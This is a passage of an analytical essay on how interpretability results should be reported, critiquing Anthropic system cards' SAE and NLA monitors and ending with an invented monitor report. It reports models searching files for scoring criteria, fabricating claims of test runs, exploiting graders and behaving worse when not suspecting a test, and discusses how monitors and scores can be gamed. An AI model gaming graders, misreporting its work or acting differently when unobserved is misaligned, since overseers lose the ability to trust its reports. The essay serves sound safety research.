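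Other fields have had similar gaps. Under the 2007 STROBE statement, a 22-item checklist for observational studies, epidemiologists should report the number of people at each stage of a study, from those potentially eligible to those in the final analysis, and give reasons for the losses. The same count for the sensitivity study by Tian and colleagues would start with about a million features, drop to a sample of 10,000, and end with the 2,061 they could test.

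In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed a short document to accompany each trained model, with results for separate groups of people and for combinations of groups. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) went further in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* and asked researchers to publish the result for every test item. Publishing every explanation score would take almost no effort, and readers could then find the lowest ones themselves.

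Publishing a checklist does not guarantee that anyone follows it. In *Impact of STROBE Statement Publication on Quality of Observational Study Reporting*, Bastuji-Garin, Sbidian and colleagues (2013) scored 456 observational studies from four dermatology journals against the STROBE checklist. The median article adequately covered 48% of the items in 2004–05, 58% in 2006–07 and 58% in 2008–10. Reporting had improved before STROBE was published, and they found no further gain afterwards. Comparing only the first and last periods would have made the checklist look responsible for the whole improvement.

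Model cards became common, but many are incomplete. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined about 32,000 cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The training section was filled in most often, while the evaluation and limitations sections were among those most often left empty. Interpretability researchers could expect similar gaps in a voluntary checklist. Journals, benchmark maintainers or audit buyers would probably have to require the awkward fields, such as exclusions and failures.

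### How Anthropic reports its findings

AI companies publish system cards, long reports on how they tested a model before release. Anthropic's cards and research papers contain some of the most detailed accounts of interpretability in practice. These accounts vary widely in how closely they match the claims in the first table.

Lindsey and colleagues report how often their circuit analysis succeeds, a figure that researchers often omit. Their attribution graphs, which trace how features lead to an output, provided "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They add that their published examples are success cases and therefore a biased sample. Readers then know that a persuasive graph for one prompt does not mean the method usually works.

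The figure would be more useful with the number of prompts, how the researchers chose them and what they counted as satisfying. Ten successes in 40 prompts would give a 95% interval from 14% to 40%, while 100 in 400 would give 21% to 29%. Similarly, in the same paper, Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned rhymes in about half of the poems they investigated. They leave open whether the model did not plan in the other half or their tool missed the features.

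The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a monitor built on SAE features. Anthropic used pairs of contrasting texts to find features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour. During training, researchers sampled transcripts of the model's work and flagged those where a feature's highest activation reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. They grouped the flagged transcripts with Claude's help, removed groups where the feature was active for uninteresting reasons, and read the most worrying ones. In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria it would be scored on.

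This is good evidence that the monitor finds episodes worth reading, but it does not establish that the feature detects strategic manipulation. Anthropic illustrates the monitor with three episodes and gives no hit rate or false-alarm rate alongside them. The number of flags would not establish it either, because a threshold at the 99th percentile flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts however good the feature is. Fifty such features with independent flags would together flag about 40%.

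Anthropic removed groups in which the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction about it. These are the near misses that *Case Study* recommends testing, so a count of them would have been a first step toward estimating a false-alarm rate. The card also warns that features related to forbidden actions encouraged those actions in some contexts and discouraged them in others. An average effect close to zero could therefore hide strong effects in opposite directions.

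More recent cards rely on NLAs, which Anthropic acknowledges sometimes invent details. Training rewards an NLA for descriptions from which it can rebuild the activation, but doesn't directly reward accuracy. The unit here is one description of one activation. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, an automated investigator used an NLA to look for differences between what the model represented internally and what it wrote. Anthropic lists ten patterns, including one in which the model internally represents something it wrote as made up.

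In its example, the model wrote that one strategy for a game "wins decisively" in its test runs, although it could not run code. The NLA described the passage as an invented account of an experiment. A reader can confirm from the transcript that no test took place, but the only evidence that the model knew this is the NLA's description.

The transcripts came mostly from an early version of the model, and Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged them as concerning, so they can show that a pattern occurs but not how often. Anthropic gives no count for any of the ten patterns. In the same card, it reports behavioural scores averaged over about 4,100 investigations with 95% confidence intervals, so it holds its interpretability results to a lower standard than its behavioural ones.

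The study of grader awareness in Claude Mythos 5 comes closer to meeting the requirements in the first table. Anthropic separated coding tasks by whether the risk of exploiting the grader was high or low, ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each transcript, and had Claude judge the descriptions in context. Awareness that seemed aimed at exploiting the grader occurred almost exclusively in the high-risk tasks, a difference that an overall rate would have hidden. Turning down the relevant directions also made the model less likely to advertise its own good conduct, so the representation had some effect on behaviour. Anthropic did this work on a different version of the model from the one it released.

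If 1% of a long transcript's tokens show awareness, a random sample of 50 tokens has a 61% chance of containing none of them, so even an NLA that always recognises awareness would often miss it. Anthropic checked the NLA by showing that probe readings were higher, on the whole, for transcripts the NLA had labelled aware. This supports the comparison between groups of tasks, but it cannot establish that the NLA was right about any one transcript, for the same reason that Robinson's state figures could not identify who was illiterate.

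For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported a share instead of examples. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) states that 43% of audit transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10 for awareness of being tested, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 means a judge model connected this awareness to a specific choice. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The criticism is fair, and the experiments on grader awareness show one way to get such an estimate.

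The 43% also depends on how often the judge is wrong. If the judge recognises a share $s$ of real cases and wrongly reports a share $a$ of the others, the true share is

$$\frac{0.43 - a}{s - a}.$$

With $s = 0.9$, the true share is 41% if the judge's false-alarm rate is 10%, but 22% if that rate is 30%. A comparison between two models is more reliable than either percentage, provided the judge makes errors at the same rate on both.

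### Objections to reporting single units

An audit can test a sample of features, since nobody can inspect millions. Testing 300 random features and the 50 that the auditor relies on, with 100 texts for each, takes 35,000 texts whether the dictionary has 65,000 features or 30 million. Van der Ben and colleagues point out that scoring descriptions already scales to millions of features, unlike causal experiments, so auditors can reserve those experiments for the few features that matter.

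Averages are often enough for a developer comparing training methods, if the same researcher tests both SAEs in the same way. But van der Ben and colleagues found that the choice of average can decide the outcome. On Pythia, the gap between Matryoshka and standard SAEs was 0.44 standard deviations for simulation, 0.10 for purity and 0.01 for fuzzing. A developer who reported only fuzzing would miss the moderate difference found with simulation. Someone who expects other people to use single features should also check the low end of the scores.

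Publishing scores for single features might lead developers to drop the worst features before the test or tune descriptions to suit the scorer. Puri and colleagues saw something like this tuning in neuron descriptions from an explainer trained to score well in simulation. But means are just as easy to manipulate. If 900 features score 0.9 and 100 score 0.3, removing the 100 raises the mean from 0.84 to 0.90, and only the share of features evaluated would reveal the removal. Auditors can make gaming harder by choosing the features after the developer has submitted the descriptions and by keeping the test texts private.

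The most serious objection comes from researchers who doubt that such scores matter at all. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in December 2025, argues for judging methods by their results on real tasks. The team spent much of 2024 improving the reconstruction and sparsity of SAEs without knowing how much error was acceptable or what a lower error would make possible. It learned more from tasks, which showed, for example, that its prediction that classifiers built on SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar data was mostly false. SAEs were useful for finding unexpected things in a model, but for a known concept researchers usually did better by building a dataset for it.

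This is a good argument against relying on explanation scores, and the statistics in the first table mostly fit it, since a hit rate on real messages is a task result. But task results are averages too. Google DeepMind describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but the rate rose to about 8% when Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with awareness of being tested. The original 0%, a task result, was misleading about how the model would act when it did not suspect a test. Google DeepMind also warns that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching only explicit statements such as "I should lie now", and then miss strategic deception. Reporting results by type of lie would expose that failure.

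*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that comparison with simpler methods will crowd out research that mainly produces understanding. That may harm the field. An auditor choosing a monitor still needs the comparison, because a feature that catches fewer harmful requests than an ordinary text classifier is worth using only if it catches some that the classifier misses.

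### A specimen report

The following invented report concerns a monitor for an English-language chat service. The monitor uses one SAE feature with the description "harmful requests".

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The feature flags requests for help with weapons or poisons |
| Claims not made | That it detects every kind of harmful request, or that it causes refusals |
| Unit | Feature 41,207 of 65,536, from layer 20 |
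| Rule | Flag a message if the feature's strength exceeds 3.2 on any token; threshold fixed before the test |
| Selection | Best of 12 candidates on 400 requests, none of them in the test |
| Evaluated share | 1,000 features sampled at random, 870 scored (1.3% of the dictionary); 130 had fewer than ten activating texts |
| Dictionary's detection scores | Mean 0.84, 5th percentile 0.61 |
| Explainer and scorer | Model A, version 2; Model B, version 1 |
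| Stability over five draws | ICC 0.62; top-ten lists share four features on average, 43 times chance |
| This feature's detection scores | 0.88 to 0.93 over the five draws |
| Retraining | A close match in four of five SAEs with new seeds |

The dictionary's scores provide context, but the claim rests on the feature's own results.

| Messages | Flagged | Rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Requests about weapons | 188 of 200 | 94% (90–97%) |
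| Requests about poisons | 182 of 200 | 91% (86–94%) |
| Requests for phishing emails | 124 of 200 | 62% (55–68%) |
| Harmful requests presented as fiction | 58 of 200 | 29% (23–36%) |
| All harmful requests in the test | 552 of 800 | 69% (66–72%) |
| Chemistry homework | 36 of 300 | 12% (9–16%) |
| Random harmless messages from the service | 20 of 10,000 | 0.2% (0.1–0.3%) |

The overall rate of 69% does not describe any of the four kinds of request, and it would change if the test mixed them in different proportions. The claim therefore covers only weapons and poisons.

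If one message in 10,000 asks for help with weapons or poisons, a million messages would contain 100 such requests. The monitor would flag about 92 of them, along with about 2,000 harmless messages, so roughly one flag in 23 would be correct. That accuracy is acceptable for choosing which messages a person should read, but not for blocking users automatically.

A text classifier with the same false-alarm rate caught 376 of the 400 requests about weapons and poisons, and the feature caught 370, including 15 of the 24 that the classifier missed. The service should therefore run both, accept a false-alarm rate of up to 0.4%, and use another method for phishing and for requests presented as fiction.
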